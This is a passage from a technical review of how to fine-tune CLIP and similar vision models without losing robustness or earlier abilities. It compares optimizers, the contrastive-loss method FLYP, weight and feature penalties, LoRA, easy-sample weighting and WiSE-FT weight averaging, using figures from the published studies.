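SGD with momentum did as well as plain SGD. Momentum corresponds roughly to Adam's m, so Adam's problem must come from dividing by √v.

### The underestimated second moment

Mrabah and colleagues attribute the collapse to a tiny training set distorting v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. Suppose, for illustration, that a weight's gradient is 3, −1, 2 and −2 on four batches. The average is 0.5, and the square root of the average square is about 2.1, so Adam moves the weight by about 0.24 times the learning rate. The step is small because the gradients from different batches partly cancel.

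With one image per class, the whole training set can fit into a single batch, which is then used at every step. If the gradient is 0.5 each time, √v is also 0.5 and the weight moves by the full learning rate. There are no other batches to reveal the disagreement between gradients, so Adam's step is four times as long.

The measurements fit this account. Mrabah and colleagues compared Adam's second-moment estimate, v, on one image per class with v on the full training set, for both encoders on EuroSAT, pets and textures. Before training began, the few-shot v was too small in all six cases, which made Adam's update about three times too large. During training, the few-shot v shrank further relative to the full-data v, and by a larger factor than the gradient did.

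As the model fits its few training images, the gradients shrink, and so do SGD's steps. Adam divides its steps by the size of recent gradients, which removes much of this effect.

To test whether step size causes the collapse, the researchers compared the size of each optimizer's first update. Adam's was 82 times as large as SGD's on EuroSAT, 126 times on textures and 213 times on pets. They then scaled down Adam's learning rate once, at the start, so that its first update was as large as SGD's. Across six datasets and all five training-set sizes, Adam's mean accuracy rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. SigLIP, a related image-text model, also recovered, from 38.9% to 76.6%.

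This is strong evidence that Adam's steps were too large, but weaker evidence that the small training set was the cause. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate regardless of the data, so it would be just as large with a batch from a large training set. Adam's poor estimate of the second moment explains a factor of about three at the start, far less than the factor of 82 to 213. Most of the initial gap comes from using the same learning rate for two optimizers that use it differently.

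Matching the first step amounts to running Adam at a learning rate of about 0.0000005 to 0.0000012 on these three datasets. Mrabah and colleagues found that lowering Adam's learning rate, or raising it gradually at the start of training, also restores its accuracy.

A comparison of the optimizers at other learning rates used textures and a set of human actions with one image per class. SGD was more accurate than Adam at all four rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01. But even the lowest rate is about 13 times the one at which Adam's first step would match SGD's on textures, so the comparison didn't reach the range where Adam works well.

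### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Kumar, Shen and colleagues | Mrabah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Full training sets | 1 to 16 per class |
| Starting head | Random | From CLIP's text encoder |
| Learning rates | Six per optimizer, chosen on ID images | 0.0001 for both |
| Main tests | ID and OOD images | New images from the same dataset |
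| Less accurate optimizer | SGD | Adam |

The learning rate probably matters most. Kumar, Shen and colleagues tried several rates, and 0.0001 was their highest for AdamW but their second-lowest for SGD. At that rate, Mrabah and colleagues were therefore comparing Adam at a high learning rate with SGD at a low one. When the first steps are matched, most of the disagreement disappears and Adam scores about a point higher than SGD.

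The head's initialization explains part of why SGD did worse than AdamW in the larger experiments. A random head produces large errors at first, which send large gradients into the encoder. In the tests with CLIP's ViT-B/16, SGD scored 8 points lower than AdamW out of distribution when starting from a random head, but less than one point lower when starting from a probed head. The few-shot experiments started from CLIP's text head, which is also a good starting point, so SGD had less of a disadvantage there.

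The amount of data may matter because it affects the number of training steps. With one image per class on EuroSAT, 30 epochs take only 30 steps, which gives SGD little time to change the first layer too much. Neither group varied the size of the training set while also tuning the learning rate for both optimizers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Adam-type optimizers can learn a task well from a small training set, as Xia's AdamW runs did with satellite images. Those runs made the model worse at other tasks, which Mrabah and colleagues' main comparisons don't cover. A CLIP model tuned with SGD on 16 pictures of each pet breed may have kept its ability to classify satellite images, since SGD stays close to the pretrained weights, but its accuracy on pets doesn't show whether it did.

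### Matching the pretraining optimizer

The first layer's large gradients seem to depend on how a model was pretrained. The BiT ResNets, which fine-tuned about equally well with SGD and AdamW, were pretrained with SGD, while the transformers and ConvNeXt were pretrained with AdamW. These models also differ in architecture, so Kumar, Shen and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet-50 with each optimizer. They repeated this with a ResNet-50 whose first layer was modified to cut the image into patches, as a transformer does.

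After pretraining with AdamW, the first layer had larger gradients than the other layers. After pretraining with SGD, it had smaller ones. Changing the architecture made little difference to this. Average OOD accuracy after fine-tuning was:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with SGD (%) | Fine-tuned with AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| AdamW | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| SGD, patches | 70.8 | 69.0 |
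| AdamW, patches | 68.5 | 69.4 |

Using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning gave the higher average every time, but by no more than 1.8 points. For models pretrained with AdamW, the benefit of also fine-tuning with AdamW came from a single dataset, Waterbirds, where it beat SGD by 8.7 points with the standard first layer and 7.8 with patches. On the other four datasets, AdamW was slightly behind SGD on average. The pretraining optimizer affects the gradients much more clearly than it affects accuracy.

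The evidence for matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining one is stronger in language models. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2, a small language model, with either AdamW or a newer optimizer called Muon. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, coding or instruction following, and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on pretraining text. For the same amount learned, the model always forgot less when fine-tuned with the optimizer used in pretraining. It could also learn the new tasks with SGD, but it forgot considerably more.

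Their explanation starts from the fact that pretraining ends near a minimum of the pretraining loss, where the gradient is close to zero. A small change Δ in the weights then raises that loss by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Halving the change cuts the rise to a quarter, which is one reason why a lower learning rate reduces forgetting so effectively. The direction matters as well, because a change along a flat direction costs little. Liu and colleagues argue that each optimizer leaves its own pattern in the pretrained network, and that further updates of the same kind suit the curvature around it better.

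They also found that full fine-tuning could learn more and forget less than LoRA when they compared the two over a range of learning rates. Comparing each method only at its best rate for the new task had made LoRA look better at preserving old knowledge. Xia chose learning rates for CLIP this way. But even at Xia's lowest rate, full fine-tuning on satellite images kept far less CIFAR-100 accuracy than LoRA did at its chosen rate, so the finding may not apply to CLIP.

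If matching optimizers works the same way for image-text models, a vision transformer pretrained with AdamW should lose less accuracy on other tasks when fine-tuned with AdamW than with SGD. The ResNet experiment tests this only partially, because it measured accuracy under distribution shift, not on unrelated tasks. A direct test would fine-tune CLIP on satellite images with each optimizer at many learning rates, then compare zero-shot accuracy on pets and CIFAR-100 between models that do equally well on the satellite images.

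## Experiments on training objectives and on which weights are trained

A lower learning rate shrinks every change to the encoder, including those needed for the new task. Other methods are more selective. Some change the loss so that training disturbs the pretrained features less, some train only a few weights, and one reduces the influence of the training images that require the biggest changes.

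### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Most methods for fine-tuning CLIP attach a head and minimise cross-entropy, a loss that CLIP's pretraining never used. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, instead keep CLIP's contrastive loss. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a river", and trains both encoders on the resulting image-caption pairs. For a batch of image vectors Iᵢ and caption vectors Tᵢ, all of length one, the loss is

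L = −Σᵢ log [exp(Iᵢ·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iᵢ·Tⱼ)] − Σᵢ log [exp(Iᵢ·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ·Tᵢ)]

The first sum is for matching images to captions, and the second is for matching captions to images. After training, the model classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does.

Goyal and colleagues tested FLYP with CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, on iWildCam's animal photographs and on satellite images. The ImageNet OOD figure is the average over the five standard shifted test sets. The animal scores are macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight, and the satellite OOD score is accuracy in the region where the model is least accurate.

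| Method | ImageNet ID / OOD | Animals ID / OOD | Satellite ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 / 58.7 | 8.7 / 11.0 | 20.4 / 18.7 |
| Linear probing | 79.9 / 57.2 | 44.5 / 31.1 | 48.2 / 30.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, text head | 81.4 / 54.8 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 68.5 / 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 / 60.5 | 49.7 / 34.7 | 68.4 / 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 / 60.2 | 52.2 / 35.6 | 68.6 / 41.3 |

FLYP beats full fine-tuning by an average of 4.2 points on the seven OOD tests. Five of the tests are versions of ImageNet, where the average gain is 5.4 points. The gain is 2.1 points on satellite images and 0.6 on animals, where FLYP's margin of error is 1.2. Weighting the three training sets equally gives an average gain of 2.7 points.

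FLYP has no clear out-of-distribution advantage over LP-FT. Across the seven tests, the two differ by less than 0.1 points on average, although FLYP is more accurate in distribution, especially on animals. Goyal and colleagues report that FLYP beats LP-FT by more than a point out of distribution, but they measured this after averaging each fine-tuned model's weights with the original CLIP's.

FLYP's advantage is sometimes larger when there are few labelled images. In one test, models classify pictures of sentences by whether the sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion. With 32 training images per class, FLYP scored 68.0%, LP-FT 63.6% and full fine-tuning 63.4%.

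### Why the contrastive loss helps

FLYP differs from ordinary fine-tuning in several ways at once, and Goyal and colleagues removed them one at a time:

- Training both encoders with cross-entropy instead of the contrastive loss lowered the animal scores by 2 points in distribution and 0.6 out of distribution. On ImageNet, it was also much worse than FLYP.
- Keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text encoder lowered the animal scores by 2.5 and 1.3 points, and also reduced accuracy on ImageNet.
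- Using one caption template on ImageNet instead of 80 made little difference.
- Adding cross-entropy to the contrastive loss made the results worse.

Neither the text encoder nor the loss alone explains the gain, and caption variety doesn't seem to matter. Goyal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly, though they call the reason an open question.

Their most surprising evidence for an exact match comes from repeated classes. In a task with two classes, half the captions in a batch are correct for any given image, yet the loss treats all but one of them as wrong. Removing these apparent mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a set of tissue images, although it should have helped.

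The formula suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose each class has one caption and a batch holds 128 images of each of two classes. In the first sum, the 128 identical captions only add a constant to the loss, so this half is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy. Removing the repeats of the correct caption would leave it counted once in the denominator and the wrong caption counted 128 times. In the second sum, images of the same class compete for the same caption. The loss pushes an image away from the caption if it has more than 1/128 of the caption's probability, which may keep the model from becoming ever more confident on easy images.

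Goyal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it probably accounts for little of the gain on ImageNet. A batch of 512 random ImageNet images covers about 400 of the 1,000 classes, so few classes appear more than once.

FLYP doesn't exactly match CLIP's pretraining either. It uses much smaller batches, and its captions contain only class names and stock phrases.

The idea has also helped in adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model to withstand small, deliberate alterations to images. In another paper called *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP's image encoder to match altered web images with their captions. Average accuracy under attack on 14 datasets was 35.6%, compared with 33.0% for cross-entropy training on ImageNet. Both the loss and the web captions seem to matter, because FLYP with ImageNet labels did no better than earlier adversarial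 methods.

### Penalties on changes in weights or features

FLYP places no limit on how far the model moves. The simplest way to add one is the L2-SP penalty (SP stands for "starting point"):

L = cross-entropy + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ is the encoder's current weights, θ₀ is its pretrained weights, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In Goyal and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, L2-SP raised average OOD accuracy from 54.8% to 57.9%, about half the gain from FLYP.

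This penalty treats all weights alike, although some affect the features far more than others. Suppose one weight multiplies an input of typical size 10 and another multiplies one of typical size 0.1. Changing either weight by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance, but the first change moves the feature by 1 and the second by 0.01. The penalty can also be large when the output hasn't changed, for example if one linear layer's weights double and the next layer's halve.

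Mukhoti and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the features. Their method, LDIFS, runs each training image through both the current encoder and a frozen copy of the pretrained one:

L = cross-entropy + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

Φ joins the outputs from five points inside the network, each scaled to length one, giving 192,000 numbers per image for a ViT-B/32. Matching only the last layer's features worked much less well in a test on satellite images. This may be because the final features of satellite images can stay the same while earlier layers lose something needed to process other images.

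The measurements support distinguishing changes in weights from changes in features. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, the weights had moved further from their pretrained values with LDIFS than with L2-SP, but the features had moved less. The features of CIFAR and traffic-sign images had also moved less with LDIFS, although its penalty used only satellite images.

A penalty on changes to the training images' features directly discourages the changes that cause distortion in Kumar and colleagues' linear model. If the penalty's weight, λ, is very large, only the head can learn, and the method becomes linear probing.

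### What the feature penalty preserves

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the penalties on the ten fine-tuning tasks in their benchmark. The table gives average accuracy on the new task and the average change in linear-probe accuracy on other tasks:

| Method | New task (%) | Change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 92.2 | −5.1 |
| Text head | 91.9 | −4.4 |
| Text head, L2-SP | 90.8 | −1.6 |
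| Text head, LDIFS | 92.0 | +0.5 |
| Probed head (LP-FT) | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| Probed head, L2-SP | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| Probed head, LDIFS | 91.7 | +0.9 |

LDIFS removed the average drop in accuracy on other tasks and barely reduced accuracy on the new one. FLYP was the most accurate on the new task but caused the most forgetting, even though it did well under distribution shift in Goyal and colleagues' tests. Keeping the pretraining loss, as FLYP does, can therefore help with new kinds of images of the same classes without protecting the features that other tasks use.

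The average change in probe accuracy can be near zero even when accuracy falls on some datasets. With a probed head and LDIFS, fine-tuning on EuroSAT raised probe accuracy on house numbers by 3.0 points, while fine-tuning on house numbers lowered probe accuracy on EuroSAT by 0.8 points.

LDIFS also reduced forgetting in image encoders that had no text training. One was a ViT-B/16 pretrained as a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. When fine-tuned on ImageNet from a probed head, it lost 4.4 points on other tasks without a penalty, 3.0 with L2-SP and 0.9 with LDIFS.

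LDIFS kept its advantage when the model learned several tasks in a row. After fine-tuning on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and overhead images, models trained with LDIFS averaged 87.1% on six datasets outside the sequence, compared with 82.1% for LP-FT. Zheng and colleagues' method, which matches the original CLIP's outputs on unrelated images, reached 83.1%. But these scores come from linear probes, which favor methods that preserve features over methods that preserve outputs.

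LDIFS also penalises harmless changes, such as a rotation of all the features together. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) instead aligns the distributions of features before and after fine-tuning by preserving which images are close neighbours in feature space. It also adds artificial feature vectors, called proxies, to cover more variety than the training images provide.

### Training only a few weights

Another way to limit the damage is to keep most weights fixed. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

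W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has n₁ rows and n₂ columns, B has n₁ rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n₂ columns. The number α is a fixed scale. The rank r is small, so A and B have far fewer weights than W₀. For example, if W₀ is a 768 × 768 matrix, it has 589,824 weights, while A and B at rank 8 have 12,288 in total, or about 2% as many.

The low rank limits which inputs the update affects. The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and the update depends only on those, so it doesn't change the layer's output for any input perpendicular to all r rows of A. But a low-rank change can still be large, since the formula doesn't limit the size of A and B.

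This may explain why LoRA's results vary so much. In Xia's experiments, LoRA preserved far more of CLIP's accuracy on other tasks than full fine-tuning did. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit when fine-tuning on ImageNet. Its LoRA model scored 72.8% on ImageNet, against 74.9% for full fine-tuning. Averaged over shifted test sets and unrelated tasks, LoRA scored 55.0%, against 56.6% for full fine-tuning and 57.4% for the original CLIP. Both studies used a ViT-B/32, but Xia trained on at most a few thousand images for six epochs, while Chopra and colleagues used all of ImageNet and a LoRA rank of 64.

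A rank of 64 gives a 768 × 768 matrix 98,304 trainable weights, a sixth of the original number. But the rank alone probably doesn't explain the difference. When Chopra and colleagues lowered the rank from 64 to 16 in their own method, which also uses LoRA, zero-shot accuracy on unrelated tasks fell only from 59.6% to 58.1%.

Adapters, as used in CLIP-Adapter, leave the encoder frozen and add a small trainable network after it. They cannot cause forgetting in the encoder, but they also cannot supply information that its features lack. Mukhoti and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, learned prompts and two adapter methods on nine tasks, and full fine-tuning was the most accurate on all nine. On tasks where it was far ahead of linear probing, such as recognizing house numbers, the adapters and learned prompts didn't close the gap.

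Training only the encoder's last block confines the damage to that block, because the earlier blocks keep producing the same intermediate features. However, the last block cannot recover details that the earlier blocks discarded. In Xia's experiments, a CLIP model trained this way kept most of its CIFAR-100 accuracy even at the highest learning rate.

All these methods make it easy to keep the original model. Removing an adapter or subtracting a LoRA update restores the pretrained encoder exactly, and each new task needs only a small extra file. This solves the problem when the user knows which task an image belongs to, but it doesn't help when one model has to handle satellite images and pets together.

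### Giving easy images more weight

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, leave the architecture alone and change how much each training image counts. Their method, FLOW, first computes the pretrained model's loss ℓᵢ on each image and then gives the image a fixed weight

wᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/τ)

where τ is the median loss. An image with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with three times the median gets 0.05. Hard images produce large gradients that pull the model away from its pretrained state, and the weighting weakens that pull. Methods that aim for robustness by training for the worst case often do the opposite and emphasise hard examples.

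Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 separately on six datasets, including flowers, cars and dog breeds. To test ImageNet accuracy afterwards, they put back the original head and normalisation layers.

| Method | ImageNet afterwards (%) | Average on the new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 36.9 | 91.8 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 44.8 | 91.6 |
| Linear probing | 79.0 | 76.5 |
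| FLOW | 76.1 | 86.3 |

FLOW lost only 2.9 points on ImageNet, compared with 42.1 for full fine-tuning, but it scored 5.5 points lower on the new tasks. With a ResNet-18, FLOW lost 4.6 points on ImageNet and full fine-tuning lost 50.2, while FLOW scored 5.1 points lower on the new tasks. This gap on the new tasks may be larger for rare or unusual classes, if most of their images are hard for the pretrained model. An average over all images would partly hide this.

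In a linear version of the problem, let e be the difference between the pretrained weights and the ideal weights for the new task. The pretrained model's squared error on an input x is (e·x)². FLOW gives little weight to inputs where this error is large, which carry the most information about how the weights need to change.

If the inputs are normally distributed and spread equally in all directions, Sanyal and colleagues' formulas imply that FLOW reduces the initial gradient to about 8% of its usual size when τ is the median loss. The gradient's direction stays the same, so in this simplest case FLOW is equivalent to a learning rate about 12.5 times lower. It converges to the same solution as ordinary fine-tuning and forgets the old task just as much, but takes longer. When the inputs are correlated, FLOW follows a different path from ordinary fine-tuning, and Sanyal and colleagues prove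 that it can reach models that simple weight averaging cannot.

Real networks are not linear, and the large gain on ImageNet may well involve more than slower training. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning over a wide range of learning rates would show how much of the gain has other causes.

### One comparison on ImageNet

These experiments use different models and tests, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Chopra and colleagues compared several methods more directly by fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with each, including two not yet discussed, TPGM and SPD. TPGM keeps each layer's weights within a certain distance of their pretrained values and learns that distance from data. SPD is a version of the L2-SP penalty that applies only when and where it seems needed.

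| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | Average of V2, Sketch and R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.4 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.6 | 62.6 | 50.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 36.6 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 73.0 | 49.6 | 71.4 | 64.7 | 48.1 |
| SPD | 82.4 | 72.8 | 49.8 | 72.1 | 64.9 | 47.9 |
| TPGM | 82.9 | 73.5 | 50.2 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 48.5 |

FLYP, SPD and TPGM all improve on ordinary fine-tuning in every column. They beat zero-shot CLIP on the average of the three shifts, but mainly because of ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP leads by about 5 points or more on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, and by at least 1.6 points on ImageNet-A.

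The three methods are within a point of each other on the three-shift average, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer the contrastive loss to a limit on weight changes. The ranking also depends on the model. With the smaller ViT-B/32, FLYP scored 72.2% on ImageNet, 2.7 points below ordinary fine-tuning, and led by only 0.3 points on the three-shift average.

Chopra and colleagues also tested zero-shot accuracy on eight unrelated datasets and found opposite results for two models. For the ViT-B/32, ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the average from 59.3% to 57.2%, and FLYP lowered it to 54.4%. Most of FLYP's extra drop came from the cars dataset, where accuracy fell from 51.5% to 33.7%. For the ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average from 64.9% to 71.5%, and FLYP raised it to 69.9%.

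Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs raised the ViT-B/16's accuracy on EuroSAT satellite images by 14 points but lowered the ViT-B/32's by 4, and it is hard to see why the two models would differ. In Mukhoti and colleagues' probes, which used a partly different set of tasks, both models lost about 3 points on average after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Until someone repeats the ViT-B/16 result, it is weak evidence that fine-tuning on ImageNet broadens a model's abilities.

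### Were the baselines tuned as carefully?

A new method can look better only because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with. To reduce this risk, Goyal and colleagues searched over learning rates and weight decay, chose settings by ID accuracy without using OOD images, and repeated most experiments five times.

The full fine-tuning scores that FLYP was compared with are low on some tasks. On flowers, full fine-tuning scored 90.4%, which is 5.5 points below a linear probe, while FLYP scored 97.7%. On cars, full fine-tuning scored 84.4% and FLYP 89.6%. But Zheng and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same CLIP model on each dataset alone without FLYP, reached 97.5% on flowers and 89.6% on cars. The two studies may have used different training sets and settings, but much of FLYP's lead on these two datasets seems to come from a weak baseline.

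The learning rate raises a similar question about the ImageNet results. Full fine-tuning averaged 54.8% on the five shifted sets, but Wortsman and colleagues' results suggest that a lower rate could bring it to around 62%, slightly above FLYP's 60.2%. FLYP might also improve at a lower rate. ImageNet accuracy isn't a reliable guide to the best rate for the shifted sets, so the comparison is fair for someone who chooses the learning rate using only ID images, but it doesn't show that the contrastive loss is needed for the gain.

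Mukhoti and colleagues trained all their models at a single learning rate, 0.00001. They tried seven strengths for the LDIFS penalty, but their training details don't include a similar search for L2-SP. Such a search probably wouldn't have reversed the result, because L2-SP did worse than LDIFS on both the new task and the other tasks, and changing the penalty's strength would normally improve one at the expense of the other.

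Chopra and colleagues chose settings by ID accuracy and used the same optimisation schedule for every baseline, which may be unfair to methods that need a different schedule. This may explain FLYP's poor ImageNet score with the ViT-B/32. They found FLYP 2.7 points behind ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, while Mukhoti and colleagues found it 0.2 points ahead with the same architecture.

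## Experiments on averaging weights before and after fine-tuning

Weight penalties and frozen layers limit how far a model's weights move during training. Wortsman and colleagues instead fine-tune as usual, then move the weights partway back by averaging them with the weights from before fine-tuning. They call this method WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning).

### How the averaging works

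The method takes three steps:

1. Build a classifier from CLIP's image encoder and a text head for the new task's classes. Call all its weights θ₀.
2. Fine-tune this classifier as usual, which gives the weights θ₁.
3. Choose a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1, and average each weight with its counterpart:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The averaged model is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Trying another α requires no further training. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned model.

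If fine-tuning changed only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Both models then have the same features g(x), so for heads W₀ and W₁,

g(x)·[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) g(x)·W₀ + α g(x)·W₁

Averaging the two models' scores can give the right answer more often than either model does alone. Suppose the original CLIP gives a sketch of a lemon 28 for lemon and 24 for orange, while the fine-tuned model wrongly gives it 24 and 26. The averages are 26 and 25, so the mixture is right. On a photograph, the original might be narrowly wrong and the fine-tuned model clearly right, and the mixture would again be right. These numbers are invented, but Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern with trained heads. The original CLIP had the larger gap between its top two scores under distribution shift, and the model with the trained head had the larger gap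 on ImageNet.

### Why averaging whole networks can work

Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder, and a network's output is not linear in all its weights together. For example, a tiny network that computes v·b·x, with one encoder weight b and one head weight v, outputs x if both weights are 1 and also if both are −1. Averaging these two networks makes both weights zero, so the output is always zero. Likewise, if two real networks are trained from different random weights, their average does no better than guessing.

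A fine-tuned model, however, starts from the pretrained weights and usually stays near them. If fine-tuning changes v by Δv and b by Δb, the average of the two outputs and the output of the averaged network differ by

α(1 − α) · Δv · Δb · x

For two changes of 0.1 and α = 0.5, the difference is 0.0025x. For the networks with weights 1 and −1, both changes are −2 and the difference is x, the entire output. Wortsman and colleagues prove that the two kinds of averaging agree exactly if the output is linear in the weights along the path from θ₀ to θ₁. Tomihari and Sato's kernel analysis of LP-FT also approximates the output as linear in the weights.

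Two networks have linear mode connectivity if accuracy stays high along the straight path between their weights. Earlier researchers observed this for networks that share part of their training, including pairs fine-tuned from the same starting point. Wortsman and colleagues found something similar between CLIP and its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, accuracy at every α was at least the weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

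In Liu and colleagues' approximation, halving a weight change cuts the rise in the old loss to a quarter. This may explain why mixing the weights from before and after fine-tuning can keep most of both abilities. If the loss on the new task rises in the same way around the fine-tuned weights θ₁, both losses are still low halfway between the two sets of weights. This assumes that neither loss peaks along the path between them, and Wortsman and colleagues describe the actual shape of the loss as an open problem.

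### Results on ImageNet

The main results are for CLIP's ViT-L/14@336px:

| Model | ImageNet | Shift average | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained head | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 58.7 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 67.2 |
| Trained head, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 63.0 | 89.6 | 79.7 | 70.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
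| Full fine-tuning, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 64.7 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 71.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, best α | 87.1 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 65.0 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 72.1 |

Averaging the fully fine-tuned model's weights with the original's raised its average accuracy under distribution shift by 8.3 points and slightly raised its ImageNet accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues' headline gains are 4 to 6 points under shift and 1.6 on ImageNet because they compare the averaged model with the trained head instead. Compared with the original CLIP, the averaged model gains 3.5 points on average under shift, with the largest gain on ImageNetV2 and only 0.4 points on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R.

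Even moving the weights slightly back toward the original CLIP helps. At α = 0.8, average accuracy under distribution shift is 73.3%, about the same as for the original CLIP, and ImageNet accuracy is 86.9%. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights further than ImageNet accuracy required, and the last part of that move caused much of the loss in accuracy under shift.

Averaging also makes the choice of learning rate less important. Full fine-tuning at a rate of 0.00003 left a ViT-B/16 with a shift average of 53.8%. Averaging with α = 0.5 raised that to 63.0% and raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 81.7%. Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the stopping point and the strength of a weight penalty, but none of these beat the best mixtures. Only a running average of the weights, kept during training, matched them.

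Averaging the weights can also improve accuracy on the new task. With α = 0.5, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning on each of seven datasets, including ImageNet and datasets of textures and cars.

### Choosing the mixing coefficient

The table's "best α" row shows scores with α chosen separately for each column, using the test images, so no single model reaches all of them. ImageNet accuracy peaks at α between 0.6 and 0.7, and the shift average peaks at 0.35. At α = 0.5, the model is within 0.3 points of the ImageNet peak and 0.5 points of the shift peak. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

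Tuning α on ImageNet images can give lower accuracy under distribution shift than the default of α = 0.5. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, chose α this way for the ViT-B/16 that Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned. Average accuracy under distribution shift was 60.6%, compared with 63.0% at α = 0.5, while ImageNet accuracy was less than a percentage point higher.

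The default suits some pretrained models better than others. This table gives ImageNet accuracy and the shift average for ALIGN and BASIC, two other families of image-text models, and for a ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT's labelled images:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
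| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

For ALIGN and the JFT model, α = 0.5 lowers ImageNet accuracy by about 2 points. For BASIC-L, the average accuracy under distribution shift at α = 0.5 is slightly below the original model's, and α between 0.1 and 0.2 gives a higher average of 85.0%. The JFT result shows that the method doesn't depend on training with captions.

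### Other kinds of shift

Wortsman and colleagues tested six more shifts. They trained only a head for the two sets of video frames and the whole classifier for the rest. Scores are accuracy, except for the macro F1 on animals:

| Test | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 |
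| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| iWildCam animals, new cameras | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |

The gains on satellite images and animals are surprising because the original CLIP is poor at both and seems to have little to contribute. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that averaging at α = 0.5 improved every baseline on DomainNet, where CLIP starts out strong, but that the baselines did better without it on the animal photos in iWildCam. Singh and colleagues, however, found that averaging helped on iWildCam with small training sets. When the original model is weak, the benefit seems to depend on the model and how it was fine-tuned, so α = 0.5 is a less safe choice.

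### Effects on unrelated tasks

Averaging can also restore zero-shot accuracy beyond the fine-tuning task. Xia fully fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT satellite images again, with three random seeds, and the models retained an average of 43.9% of CLIP's original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. Averaging with the original encoder at α = 0.5 raised retention to 90.8%. Accuracy on EuroSAT was 94.5% after averaging, compared with 97.2% in Xia's main full fine-tuning runs. Both figures for the averaged model are close to Xia's LoRA results of 95.2% accuracy and 86.4% retention.

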